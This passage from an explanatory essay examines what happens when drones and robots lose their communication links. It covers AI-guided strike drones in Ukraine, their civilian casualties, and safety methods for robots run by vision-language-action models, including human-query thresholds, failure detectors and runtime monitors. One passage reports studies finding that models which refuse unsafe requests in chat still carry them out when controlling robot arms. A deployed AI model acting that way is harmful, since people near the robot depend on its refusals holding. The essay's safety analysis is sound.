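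Ukraine uses similar drones. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes one whose software takes control for the last 500 metres of the flight, and dozens of Ukrainian units already fly it. VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* recounts an attack near the village of Borysivka that involved another, the Bumblebee. A Russian drone team had apparently moved into abandoned warehouses there. Two Ukrainian pilots attacked with ordinary drones, but jamming cut their links and the drones fell. A third crew then tried a Bumblebee. The navigator confirmed the target by comparing the video with a digital map, and the pilot locked on and handed control to the drone. Near the ground, the drone lost all contact with its crew but still hit the outer wall and exploded. It is unclear whether it hurt anyone.

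Another drone filmed the attack, so people could watch how it ended but could no longer influence it. In the ICRC's terms, jamming had removed their means of acting but left them at least some awareness of the situation.

### What the operator can no longer do

Once the link has failed, nobody can call off the attack. A family might drive up beside the target, or the soldiers in it might surrender. A pilot who saw this could steer the drone into an empty field, but software that only follows the target's shape would not turn the drone away.

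The software can also switch to the wrong object. Footage from January 2024 showed a Russian Lancet, a more expensive attack drone, lock on to an armoured vehicle, then swerve at the last moment and hit a pile of debris, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). On a busy street, the same fault could send a drone into a passing car.

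Both dangers grow with the time between the operator's last chance to intervene and the explosion. At an assumed speed of 100 km/h, a drone covers 500 metres in 18 seconds. The scene can change in that time, but it will usually still be roughly as the operator last saw it. That is much less likely after ten minutes.

The Ukrainian news agency UNN interviewed manufacturers and analysts in 2026 for *Without GPS and constant communication*. Irina Terekh, chief executive of the weapons maker Fire Point, said that a human should make the final decision. Fire Point also described software that keeps a drone on course through a long loss of communication and then recognises the target. A human can still make the final decision, but only before contact is lost, and it may be out of date by the time the drone arrives.

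A drone that follows its target after jamming is clearly more dangerous to bystanders than one that keeps its link. It is less clear whether it is more dangerous than an ordinary drone that also loses its link. The two that failed near Borysivka came down out of control. A drone that continues to a target its operator checked seconds earlier may endanger fewer bystanders than one that falls at random, at least if the operator checked properly and the software keeps tracking the right object.

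### The V2U and its missing modem

The V2U, another Russian drone, gives people much less control over what it hits. Its first known use in combat was in February 2025. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* summarises findings that Ukraine's military intelligence directorate, the HUR, published in June 2025. The HUR said that the drone could "autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence", and that it also carried a mobile network modem through which an operator could fly it manually.

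Much of the public information about the V2U comes from Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian military radio specialist known as "Flash". He works closely with the Ukrainian armed forces and has inspected recovered drones. In mid-May 2025 he said that Russia was using 30 to 50 V2Us a day and training their software in the process.

CSIS reports that the V2U drones Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 contained a modem, while those from October and November had no device for communicating with an operator. Mezha's *Enemy AI drone V2U now able to operate completely without communication* quotes Beskrestnov as saying that at least three such drones had turned up. He believes jamming cannot disrupt the drone's control or navigation because "there is nothing to suppress".

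A drone without a link has no control signal for the enemy to jam, but its own side cannot correct it. The table compares how much control humans have in each case. It assumes the same speed of 100 km/h and uses CSIS's estimate that the electric V2U can fly 40 to 60 kilometres.

| | Piloted, link working | Human picks target, then link fails | No link, software picks target |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a human decides | The target, until impact | The target, before the link fails | The mission, before launch |
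| Time before impact when nobody can intervene | Almost none | 18 seconds over the last 500 metres | 24 to 36 minutes over the full range |
| Who could notice a civilian arriving | The pilot | Nobody who could act on it | Only the software, if its developers trained it to |

### The attack on Velykyi Burluk

In May 2025, Beskrestnov reported that seven V2Us had attacked the village of Velykyi Burluk in the Kharkiv region. He said the drones had apparently detected a cluster of vehicles near a parcel-delivery office and people at a nearby market. They formed a circle in the air before diving, and he thought they used colours painted on their wings to stay in formation.

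CSIS describes what appears to be the same attack in firmer terms. It says the group of drones left a preplanned mission after detecting vehicles and civilians, and it treats this as evidence that the drones chose their targets and made decisions as a group. CSIS is more careful about the coordination, and calls the explanation about wing markings an inference it cannot confirm.

When Beskrestnov announced the drones without modems, he added that a drone had already attacked a crowd in a market. Mezha's report gives no place, date or number of victims. He may have meant Velykyi Burluk, in which case the two stories describe the same event.

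The seven drones that attacked Velykyi Burluk in May probably had a channel to an operator, because Ukraine was still finding modems in V2Us in June and July. The attack is therefore not evidence that V2Us began attacking civilians after Russia removed the link.

It may not show a software error either. Long War Journal offers two explanations, assuming that the targets were civilian and that the drones identified them without help. The software might have failed to tell civilian vehicles from military ones, or its developers might have trained it to attack civilian vehicles because soldiers on both sides often drive them. A person may also have seen the vehicles and chosen to attack them, since the HUR said that an operator could fly the V2U by hand.

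### What wreckage and flight paths can prove

The evidence about the V2U comes largely from Ukraine's side of the war, partly because the drones land in Ukraine. Ukraine also has an interest in showing that Russian weapons are indiscriminate. CSIS monitored more than 150 Russian Telegram channels for its study and checked its findings against interviews with Ukrainian military personnel and foreign experts on the Russian armed forces, but it relies on Ukrainian technical analysis for what is inside the V2U. When the HUR, Beskrestnov and CSIS agree, they may be drawing on the same few wrecks.

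If a drone's wreckage contains a computer powerful enough to recognise vehicles, the drone could have picked its own target, but this doesn't prove that it did so on a particular flight. A missing antenna doesn't prove it either. Antena 3's *Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă* points out that a drone without one might follow a stored route to fixed coordinates. It adds that some V2U tests covered only the final approach, after a human had chosen the target.

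Flight paths are also hard to interpret. Ukrainian specialists who spoke to CSIS studied footage of a Lancet attacking a fast Ukrainian naval drone and concluded from the Lancet's movements that a human had probably been steering it. The manufacturer's claim that the Lancet had hit such targets therefore may not show that its software had become very capable. The specialists may well be right, but their conclusion depends heavily on judgement. A circle before an attack could be a joint decision by seven drones, a manoeuvre programmed in advance, or a pilot taking time to look.

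The Institute for the Study of War, another Washington think tank, argued in June 2025 that neither army was using AI drones at scale, and that drones with image recognition still needed a human to identify the target. It included reports that some Russian drones chose targets without an operator's approval, but treated this as a field test. Both armies had meanwhile turned to drones that trail a thin optical cable, which jamming cannot affect, so the pilot keeps full control.

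Part of that assessment is now out of date. Three months later, Russia was reportedly launching thousands of Molniyas a month with target-following software as standard. The institute's caution about drones that choose their own targets remains better justified. If Beskrestnov's figure of 30 to 50 V2Us a day was right, Russia was launching roughly 900 to 1,500 a month, which is more than a small test. But nobody has established how many of those drones chose their own targets, and CSIS says only that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous system in combat.

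### Three deaths in Zaporizhzhia

The best-documented case came a year later, on 6 July 2026, when a small Russian drone dived towards a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, a city about 14 kilometres from the front. It hit the wall of a nearby building and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men aged 41 and 48. The New York Times investigated the attack and concluded that an experimental AI system had guided the drone.

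Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists the evidence. The drone was a type of Molniya that does not need an operator to lock on to a target. It flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Drones from these attacks had cameras but no antennas, and each contained a small commercial computer. The memory was not encrypted, so Ukrainian experts could look at stored images of the terrain and at code that, they said, showed which kinds of object the software was trained to attack, including propane tanks. Operators had sent the drone to a specific gas station, where the software was supposed to find the exact target. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) also reports that operators sent the drone to that station.

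This is much stronger evidence than anything about Velykyi Burluk, because the code bears directly on how the drone picked its target. But it comes from Ukrainian officials and experts. The reporters saw the wrecks of two similar drones that had failed to explode, but the article does not cover the wreck of the one that killed three people. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* reports that Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, called the attack the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system, provided that the findings are confirmed. If she is right, the attack on a market crowd that Beskrestnov mentioned either killed nobody or is not as well documented.

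Even if every finding is correct, it is hard to say how much the lack of a link contributed to the deaths, because people chose the gas station before launch. Officials in Zaporizhzhia say that Russia aimed its test drones at fuel pumps and propane tanks as well as at military recruitment centres. An operator who had deliberately sent a drone to a gas station might have seen the customers on the video and attacked anyway, and a pre-programmed drone would have flown to the same place.

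The drone's mistake was failing to get past a building. A skilled pilot might have flown around the wall and hit the propane tanks, perhaps killing more people, but another might have seen the young woman running and turned away. The Austrian colonel Markus Reisner makes this argument in *AI sama izbrala tarčo, trije mrtvi*, a report on the Slovenian news site 24ur. He says a remote pilot can hesitate or change their mind at the last moment, and he doubts that a machine will ever be capable of mercy.

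Distribution shift may also have played a part. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, told The New York Times that the drone was a pre-programmed tool trained in virtual reality to follow particular objects. Real streets differ from simulated ones, and people in Zaporizhzhia have begun to add to the difference by stretching plastic sheets at an angle over gas tanks so that the software won't recognise the shape. Nobody has said publicly what the drone does if it finds no tank. A drone built to crash into something has no obvious safe state, whereas a civilian aircraft without a link eventually lands. Some of the drones in these attacks did not explode, which left people to deal with live explosives on the ground.

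### How often the software goes wrong

None of these cases includes an error rate, and the available reports are a poor substitute for one. The Institute for the Study of War reports that in May 2025, a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested target-following drones for almost two years called the technology "raw". He said that it usually worked on fixed-wing drones, which fly longer distances, but that small quadcopters were harder to bring within range of a target and struggled to follow moving targets. He also said that the quadcopters' cameras could not recognise a target 500 metres away.

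By 2026, the drone that NPR described was switching to software control at just that distance, which suggests real progress. But the distance is not a measure of how often the software then hits the right target, and NPR's main source on the drone runs the company that makes it. The Bumblebee had flown more than 1,000 combat missions by one spring, according to its manufacturer's documents, and pilots said the number had since grown several times over. The count doesn't show how many of those drones hit something other than their target. Russian analysts who examined a captured Bumblebee thought the technology would prove effective, though they noted many limitations in what they took to be a prototype.

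Published footage isn't a fair sample of attacks because military units tend to post their successes. Reports by journalists and investigators aren't either, because they go where civilians have died. Calculating a useful error rate would require the number of launches, what each drone hit and what its operators wanted it to hit. For drones without a link, even the army that launched them may not have this information. However, Antena 3 notes that Russian forces often fly reconnaissance drones that can record the results, and that Ukrainians suspect spies in the city of reporting the damage.

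Even a small error rate matters at this scale. If a hypothetical one in 100 target-following drones switched to the wrong object, 22 of the 2,200 launched each month would do so. The number of people they killed would depend on what was nearby.

The lack of feedback also makes errors harder to fix. Unlike Perseverance, a one-way drone without a link sends nothing back, so its developers may not learn for days, or ever, that it attacked the wrong target. Until they do, they may keep launching drones with the same fault.

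### The argument for doing without a link

Vitaliy Goncharuk, who chaired Ukraine's AI committee from 2019 to 2023, thinks armed forces should move quickly to systems that need no link. In *Chasing True AI Autonomy* (Goncharuk, 2025), he counts a machine as truly autonomous only if it can carry out an entire mission without human instructions or outside data. People would still set the goals for the next few years, but within five years he wants machines that can set their own missions based on what is happening on the battlefield.

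His first reason is jamming. If an army cannot count on a communication link or satellite navigation, he argues, it has to make the machine intelligent enough to operate alone. He also points to a shortage of pilots. Basic training takes at least three months, according to a member of a Ukrainian drone unit, and pilots get tired. They have also become prime targets in Ukraine, and a drone without a pilot exposes nobody to that danger. He believes Russia and China are already building systems that can operate alone, and that an army that keeps relying on links will lose to one that does not.

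Goncharuk writes that nearly 47% of missions by Ukraine's ground robots have involved delivering supplies or evacuating the wounded, and that most of the robots still depend on remote control. If a robot loses its link while carrying a wounded person, it can stop in the open, where stopping is the most dangerous thing it can do. Software that drove on to a shelter could save that person's life, which might justify the risk of an occasional wrong turn.

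Goncharuk's company develops autonomous systems for drones and robots, so he would profit if armies took his advice. His account of jamming matches what others who study this war describe. His argument is weaker when it goes from robots that move without a link to robots that attack without one. A robot that carries a casualty home has to find its way and avoid obstacles, but it doesn't have to select people to attack. His article treats navigation and attack as forms of the same autonomy and mentions ethical considerations only in passing.

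There are also other ways to deal with jamming besides onboard intelligence. Optical cables let a human control a drone all the way to the target, but they add weight and limit its range. Another compromise is for a human to pick the target and the drone to follow it. Goncharuk's case is most persuasive for attacks on distant moving targets under heavy jamming, where an army has fewer alternatives.

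Some experts say that future weapons should be required to carry AI. Weapons that can't be recalled are not new. An artillery shell has no link either, and once fired it hits whatever is there when it lands. Antena 3 reports the view that a weapon that can look at its target before striking is safer than a shell, even if it sometimes makes mistakes.

Gunners, however, choose where a shell should land, and it lands soon after they fire. A drone that searches for a target may attack a place nobody had in mind, half an hour after launch. In that respect it is more like the ICRC's landmine example, in which nobody chose the victim, except that a drone also travels. A drone that hits its target more reliably than a shell could still endanger more civilians if it searches a large area for targets.

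### The danger of a weapon nobody can recall

One expert in UNN's article gives the example of a drone that has to fly 200 kilometres on its own. If an error occurs on the way, he says, the drone could act against its purpose and threaten friendly forces or civilians, so he expects operators to remain necessary in the medium term. The military analyst Oleksii Hetman adds that such software compares camera images with stored examples and does not understand a situation as an operator does.

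The risk to friendly troops deserves more attention because it gives armies a selfish reason for caution. Soldiers on both sides drive the same kinds of civilian vehicle and sometimes capture each other's equipment. The front can also move during a flight. If a crew is warned that its own side has just taken a village, it can't update a drone that has no link, so the drone still uses the information loaded before launch.

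Civilians face the same problem with less protection, because they cannot tell the drone's crew where they are. Human Rights Watch's *Hunted From Above* (2025) notes that the laws of war require attackers to cancel an attack when it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. A pilot with a link can do that until shortly before impact. Without a link, nobody can cancel the attack after launch, so it will stop only if the software recognises that something is wrong. The ICRC and human rights organisations strongly oppose AI weapons that attack without a human in the decision, and governments have discussed these weapons at the United Nations.

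A limit that people set before launch can preserve some control. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a Swedish drone chose and bombed a target by itself but relied on a map that a human had drawn. If a map marks where a drone may attack, that human decision applies for the whole flight. Its value depends on the drone knowing where it is, which is difficult when jamming blocks satellite navigation, and on no civilians entering the area after the map is drawn.

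### Human pilots who attacked civilians

These arguments assume that a human with a link to the drone would try to avoid killing civilians. But in the southern Ukrainian city of Kherson, many Russian pilots apparently tried to hit them. Human Rights Watch documented at least 45 drone strikes there that appeared to target civilians or civilian objects deliberately. The pilots flew small drones from as far as 25 kilometres away, using live video from the drones.

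On 28 September 2024, Anastasia Pavlenko, a 23-year-old mother of two, was cycling to an appointment when a drone took off from a roof and followed her for almost 300 metres. Video from the drone shows her swerving across the road for at least 13 seconds before it drops an explosive beside her. She survived with injuries to her neck, leg and ribs. A human pilot can hesitate, as Reisner says, but this one attacked despite having a clear view of her, working controls and at least 13 seconds to reconsider.

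Other attacks hit ambulances, buses, grocery stores and people repairing water pipes. Kherson's city authorities counted at least 30 civilians killed and 483 injured by drones between 1 May and 16 December 2024. The population of Antonivka, a suburb on the river that separates the two armies, fell from 4,570 to 2,300 between May and December.

Researchers interviewed 59 people, 36 of them survivors or witnesses, and analysed 83 videos from Telegram channels linked to the Russian military. They matched a witness's account with video of the attack in eight cases. The Russian government did not answer their questions. The evidence that pilots deliberately attacked civilians is strong, but it can't show how often they did so, because a pilot who saw a civilian and turned away would have left no victim to interview and no video that the channels would want to post.

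The attacks on Kherson therefore show that how well a link protects civilians depends on the person using it. They don't show that software would be safer for civilians than human pilots are. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company makes the drone in NPR's report, says that people can use any tool for good or bad and that a human decides how. His point fits Kherson well, but it fits less well when an autonomous drone attacks something nobody intended, because no human made that decision.

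A commander who wants to attack civilians could still do so with a drone that has no link. He could send it to a market or a gas station, and no pilot could refuse at the last moment. It would also be harder to prove what he had done. Human Rights Watch used video that the drones had sent back, and that Russian channels had published, to show that the pilots in Kherson knew whom they were attacking. It wants armies to keep flight logs and let investigators see them, but a drone without a link sends no video, and the explosion usually destroys its log. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia could read the software because nobody had encrypted it, but the developers can easily fix that.

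## Robots run by large AI models on board or over a network

The drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia each carried a small commercial computer, powerful enough to run software that recognised a few kinds of object. Developers of civilian robots want machines that can carry out almost any spoken request. The AI models that come closest to this are often so large that they run in a data centre, so the robot depends on a network.

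### From an instruction to a movement

A vision-language-action model (VLA) receives camera images, an instruction and, typically, the positions of the robot's joints. It outputs numerical commands for a short movement. The robot makes the movement, the cameras supply new images, and the cycle repeats. Developers train the model on images, text and recordings of robots at work.

The robot may keep moving while the model calculates. If its hand moves at half a metre per second and the model takes a fifth of a second, the hand will be 10 centimetres from where the images showed it when the new command arrives. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), a survey of the field, lists a method that corrects for this by giving the model the robot's predicted position at the moment the command takes effect. If the model runs in a distant data centre, the network adds its own delay, which varies and is harder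 to predict.

A job such as tidying a room takes many steps. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, plans them with a reasoning model called Gemini Robotics ER 2 (Parada 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). The model talks to the user, monitors the room, passes the steps to the VLA and tracks whether each one has succeeded. Beneath the VLA, conventional control software can keep the robot balanced and limit the force of its movements.

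### What a robot loses with its network

When the network fails, a robot built this way can lose access to its human operator, its larger AI model and any remote safety checks at the same time. The military aircraft described earlier lost contact with their crews but kept their control software, which was on board.

Google DeepMind also makes a VLA for robots that have to operate without a network. Parada (2025), in *Gemini Robotics On-Device brings AI to local robotic devices*, presented the first version as suitable for places with "intermittent or zero connectivity". But she also wrote that the company handled semantic safety through its Live API, an online service. Semantic safety concerns the meaning of an action, such as whether the liquid in a bottle is safe to drink, rather than its speed or force. A robot without a connection could still run the VLA but could not use the Live API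 to check semantic safety.

Google DeepMind leaves much of the safety work to whoever builds the robot. *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) recommends three layers of protection: a reasoning model to judge whether an action is safe in context, low-level controllers to prevent collisions and manage balance and force, and safety mechanisms specific to the hardware. The user has to supply all three because they are separate from the vision-language-action (VLA) model. Google's *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card* (2025) gave similar advice.

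The reasoning model is the hardest of these to supply offline. Google DeepMind offers its own, ER 2, over an internet connection (*Gemini Robotics ER 2*, 2026). A user could install another developer's smaller model on the robot, but would then have to find out how well it recognises danger. Google DeepMind also forbids using ER 2 for safety-critical work, including healthcare, transport and other settings where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. A hospital therefore could not rely on it for safety even with a perfect connection.

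*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the model halted a humanoid robot when a person was nearby and let it resume only once the area was clear. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes a similar feature of an earlier version as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system" and tells users that safe use is their responsibility. A model that usually detects people is a useful addition to a light curtain but doesn't replace one.

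| Where the software runs | What still works after the network fails |
|---|---|
| VLA and reasoning model in a data centre | Low-level controllers and the lost-link routine |
| VLA on the robot, reasoning model in a data centre | The robot can still move, but no reasoning model checks whether its actions make sense |
| VLA and reasoning model on the robot | Everything except remote human help, but usually with smaller models |

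A robot with only its vision-language-action (VLA) model on board needs particular care, because it can still act after losing its connection to the software that checks its actions. Its builder has to decide what the robot does then. If it stops, every network fault will strand it, much as the blackout stranded Waymo's cars. If it keeps operating, it does so without one of its safeguards, and people nearby will see no difference.

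How much protection a robot loses when it is cut off from a remote AI model depends on how good the model's safeguards were. Large general-purpose models can control robots directly, and developers train them to refuse harmful requests. They can also explain a refusal, which a vision-language-action model (VLA) that produces only movements cannot do. *Inspect Robots* (2026) tested six large general-purpose models with four unsafe instructions. Four of the six, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, refused in most trials to mutilate a human-shaped object. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) compared how seven models responded to unsafe requests, such as putting a screwdriver into a toaster, in text, in simulation and on a real two-armed robot. It concluded that refusals in text do not carry over to robot control. If that is right, a robot that loses its connection to such a model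 loses less protection than the model's behaviour as a chatbot would suggest.

### Why the onboard model is usually smaller

A robot's size, weight and battery limit which computer it can carry. *Onboard AI* (Miller and Lohn, 2023), a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, describes these limits. The best models perform a huge number of calculations for each answer, so they need fast processors with plenty of memory. These often draw more power than a small machine can supply, and packaging can make a chip ten times heavier. Radiation and extreme temperatures rule out other chips. The main computer on the Mars rover Perseverance uses re-engineered processors from the 1990s and has less computing power than a smartphone.

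Miller and Lohn compared the largest and smallest versions of YOLOv7, a program that finds and labels objects in images. The largest scored about 57% on a standard measure of precision but needed hardware that a small drone could neither carry nor power. The smallest was a twenty-fifth of the size and needed a sixtieth of the calculations, so a small drone could run it, but it scored only 38.7%. These figures are from 2023, and chips and models have improved since.

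The loss of performance is much smaller on other tasks. Miller and Lohn found that Google's translation models for smartphones performed about as well as those in its data centres. A buyer therefore can't assume that an onboard model is poor, but a demonstration that used a larger model isn't a sound basis for judging it either. CSET's *Summary of ‘Onboard AI’* warns that many onboard systems will perform worse than controlled demonstrations suggest, which makes testing more important.

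GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, examined the same problem in military drones in *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*. According to the paper, small specialised models react quickly but cannot handle many complex decisions. Large general-purpose models can consider context when making decisions, but they have not been shown to do so reliably in changing conditions, and they are too slow for many of a drone's tasks. The most capable models would probably have to run elsewhere, making the drone depend on a link that an enemy can jam. GovAI expects armed forces to use less robust systems anyway, especially where no civilians or friendly troops are present.

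GovAI estimates that it will take at least one to three years before models as capable as today's best can fit on most drones. The estimate covers only when a drone could carry such a model, and flying well with it will also require faster responses and better performance. By then, data centres will probably be running better models still, so losing its link may still make a drone less capable. More capable onboard models also raise concerns, and the research organisation RAND has proposed limits on onboard AI.

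A robot may make dangerous errors more often when it loses its link and a smaller onboard model replaces the remote one. The earlier invented example assumed the same error rate with and without the link. Suppose instead that the remote model makes one such error in 1,000 hours and the onboard model makes three. With a link, if each error takes half a minute to correct, the robot spends half a minute per 1,000 hours in uncorrected danger. Without a link, if the robot can stop itself in two minutes, the total is six minutes, twelve times as much. Slower correction accounts for a factor of four and the smaller model for a factor of three.

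The fixed routine in that example scored 10 minutes, so the small model would still be safer than a pre-programmed robot unless it made more than five errors in 1,000 hours. But if the model could not stop itself and each error lasted half an hour, its total would be 90 minutes.

Engineers are trying to narrow the gap. *Towards Agentic Robots* lists one method that compresses a VLA by storing each weight as one of three values, and another that splits the VLA between the robot and a data centre and adjusts to changes in the network. Splitting works better with a poor connection than with none, unless the robot can also run the whole model by itself.

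### Tests in unfamiliar conditions

Google DeepMind tested its 2025 onboard VLA on tasks the company chose, and the model performed only slightly worse than the company's flagship. The tests varied the appearance of the scene, the meaning of the instruction and the movements required. The flagship succeeded in roughly 60 to 75% of attempts, depending on what was varied, and the onboard model in 52 to 74%. The previous best onboard model succeeded in 11 to 36%.

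LIBERO-Plus, a set of simulated tests from 2025, examined distribution shift more systematically. Leading VLAs had been completing about 95% of the original LIBERO tasks, such as moving objects on a table. LIBERO-Plus varied the layout of the objects, the camera's viewpoint, the robot's starting position, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background and the sensor noise. Modest changes could reduce success to below 30%, and the models were especially sensitive to viewpoint and starting position. Changes in wording had little effect, but further tests suggested that this was because the models tended to ignore the instruction altogether. A model can do that and still score well if each familiar scene comes with a familiar task.

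Knocking a camera out of place in a warehouse could cause a similar drop. A human watching over a link might soon see the robot missing its target and stop it. Without a link, the robot will keep missing unless it detects the problem itself.

Google DeepMind's newer onboard model learns to control new robots much faster than the older one. The company trained both models on small amounts of data from robots not used in the main training. On the SO101 robot, the newer model's success rate rose from 6.7% to 53.3% as the amount of data increased, while the older model reached only 6.7%. On the two-armed Dexmate, the newer model reached 75.6% and the older one 33.3%. Google DeepMind still lists unfamiliar tasks as a known limitation. It tested the model mainly on two-armed robots that stand in one place and considers the risks of mobile robots outside the model's current scope.

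These success rates measure whether a robot finishes its task, not whether it works safely. A robot can put a coffee pot on a burner and hit something else on the way. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes SafeVLA-Bench, which checks simulated runs against safety rules that must hold throughout. Models that completed more than 90% of their tabletop tasks were unsafe in 18 to 28% of runs. Fewer than 10% of runs failed, so even at the lower figure, more than 8% of all runs must have been both successful and unsafe.

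In another set of simulated household tasks, 38 to 56% of successful runs broke at least one safety rule. A company that counts only completed tasks could therefore approve a model for unsupervised work without knowing how often it is dangerous. The percentages don't show how much harm a real robot would have done. *When the World Is the Test Suite* cites an evaluation in which researchers stopped testing a large model on a real robot after its unsafe actions damaged the hardware.

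### Knowing when to ask a human

A robot that can recognise when it is unsure can ask for help before it makes a mistake. In 2023, researchers at Princeton University and Google DeepMind introduced KnowNo, a statistical method for deciding when a robot should ask. A language model proposes several actions and scores them, and the robot discards those with low scores. If exactly one action remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a human.

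KnowNo sets the cut-off by conformal prediction, a technique that uses examples where people already know the right action. Suppose engineers collect 99 examples and want the right action to score at or above the cut-off at least 90% of the time. They record the model's score for the right action in each example, sort the scores from lowest to highest, and use the tenth as the cut-off. The right action scored at least that much in 90 of the 99 examples. In general, for *n* examples and a permitted error rate *ε*, the cut-off is the score in position *ε × (n + 1)* from the bottom, rounded down, which here is 0.1 × 100 = 10.

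In this example, the cut-off is 0.20. A nurse tells a care-home robot to bring a resident her tablets, and there are two similar boxes on the shelf. The table gives invented scores for two versions of the scene.

| Possible action | Score with the labels hidden | Score with the labels visible |
|---|---|---|
| Bring the white box | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Bring the blue box | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Bring the tablet computer | 0.10 | 0.04 |
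| Do nothing | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Both boxes score above 0.20 when their labels are hidden, so the robot asks the nurse which one to bring. When the labels are visible, only the white box scores above 0.20, and the robot fetches it.

If the nurse is elsewhere and the link has failed, the robot can only stop or guess. Stopping leaves the resident without her tablets, and choosing the white box will be wrong 45% of the time if the scores match the true probabilities. Suppose the robot is unsure in 200 out of 1,000 requests and its best guess would be wrong in 40% of those. With a link, a human can answer all 200 questions, but without one the robot either leaves 200 requests undone or makes 80 mistakes. The value of the human's answer depends on how bad those mistakes are and how often the human is right. The off-switch game, a formal model of human correction, makes this relationship precise.

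Even with a working link, the method allows some errors. In up to one request in ten, the right action may fall below the cut-off. If a wrong action is then the only one left, the robot carries it out without asking. Engineers could aim to keep the right action in 99% of requests instead of 90%, but this would lower the cut-off and leave more actions to choose from, so the robot would usually ask more questions.

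The 90% guarantee also applies only if new situations come from the same distribution as the examples. If engineers collected the examples in well-connected buildings, the guarantee may not hold in a basement or after a storm, where the robot is more likely to lose its link. It could then be confidently wrong when nobody can correct it.

Parada reports that in 2026 Google DeepMind introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, a set of tests. Some of them measure whether a reasoning model can predict that a task is impossible and ask for human help when uncertain. An offline robot may not have that reasoning model, and its onboard VLA cannot ask a question by itself because the VLA produces only movements.

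A robot with suitable onboard software could ask someone nearby instead. That might work well in a warehouse, but in a care home the nearest person may be a resident who doesn't know which pills are hers.

### Noticing a failure in progress

A robot that asks before acting can still choose the right box and then drop it. SAFE, a failure detector published in 2025, uses a VLA's internal signals to estimate how likely the current attempt is to fail. If the estimate rises high enough, the robot can stop or ask for help before the task ends.

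A separate model can also watch the robot's cameras. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 looks for spills, slips and misalignments in continuous video. They also tested how well it follows a task's progress by having it place video frames in five bands, from just begun to nearly complete. It was right 57.4% of the time, better than the other models tested and compared with about 20% for random guessing. In another test, it had to find the moment of an important event, such as when to stop pouring coffee. It scored 91.3%, with an average error of 0.96 seconds.

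The detector's response time of 0.96 seconds is useful for deciding when to begin the next step, but it is long for a robot near a person. An arm moving at 25 centimetres per second travels 24 centimetres in that time. The standard version of the detector also runs over the network, so a robot that loses its link to the operator may lose the detector too.

False alarms are a bigger problem when a robot has no link to an operator. Suppose a robot fails dangerously in 10 out of 1,000 tasks. A detector catches nine of these failures but also raises a false alarm in 5% of the other 990 tasks, or about 50. Only nine of the 59 alarms are real. A remote operator could check each alarm and let the robot continue if nothing was wrong. Without an operator, the robot may stay stopped after all 59, and its owner will be tempted to make the detector less sensitive. In the earlier example, a learned robot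 had to catch a little over 71% of its errors within two minutes to match the fixed routine. By that standard, the less sensitive detector could miss at most two of the ten failures.

### A simple controller that takes over

In runtime assurance, a separate monitor measures quantities such as the robot's speed and its distance from people, so the learned model does not have to detect its own errors. While these quantities stay within set limits, the learned model controls the robot. When one nears its limit, a simple controller takes over and slows or stops the robot. Perseverance's safety calculation has a similar purpose, though it rejects a dangerous path before the rover starts along it.

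Engineers can check the simple controller far more thoroughly than a large neural network. According to *Computing on the Fly* (Butler, Stewart and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop about civilian drones, the network is hard to verify because it may give different outputs for identical inputs, and may stay within a limit throughout training but violate it in a new situation.

To set a limit on distance, engineers have to work out how much room the robot needs to stop. Let *v* be its speed, *d* the delay before it starts to brake, *a* the rate at which it slows down and *m* a safety margin. If the person ahead stands still, the simple controller must take over at a distance of

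*v × d + v² / (2a) + m*

For a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second, with a delay of 0.2 seconds, braking at 1.5 metres per second squared and a margin of 0.3 metres, this comes to 0.3 + 0.75 + 0.3 = 1.35 metres. If someone is walking towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, they cover another 1.92 metres in the 1.2 seconds it needs to stop, so the limit rises to 3.27 metres. A robot with that limit would keep stopping in a busy corridor. Halving its speed would reduce the limit to about 1.76 metres, which may be more practical.

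The calculation also depends on correct measurements. If the distance comes from the same vision software that guides the robot, both the learned model and the monitor can fail to account for a person the software misses. Cruise's car had a similar weakness when its software misjudged where the pedestrian was. A separate distance sensor reduces this danger, though it can also have blind spots.

The monitor must also finish its work in time. Butler and colleagues warn that learned software rarely has a guaranteed maximum calculation time, and that heat or power-saving can cause irregular delays when a drone has little margin for error. They recommend monitors that respond to unusual behaviour, uncertainty or broken limits by starting a cautious fallback or bringing a human back in. A robot without a link can use only the fallback, which has to be safe for that machine.

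Limits on a robot's speed, distance, force and permitted area are easy to define, but it is harder to define a limit that rules out delivering the wrong medicine. A robot that brings a resident somebody else's tablets can move at the same speed, along the same path and with the same force as one that brings the right ones. *AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) gives the example of pouring boiling water, where the movement is the same whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. A robot could also put a screwdriver into a toaster without breaking any speed or distance limit.

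Even physical hazards can be hard to measure. Butler and colleagues note that a drone's vision software may recognise a flat roof without establishing whether it can bear the drone's weight. Perseverance's calculation similarly does not establish whether sand can bear the rover's weight.

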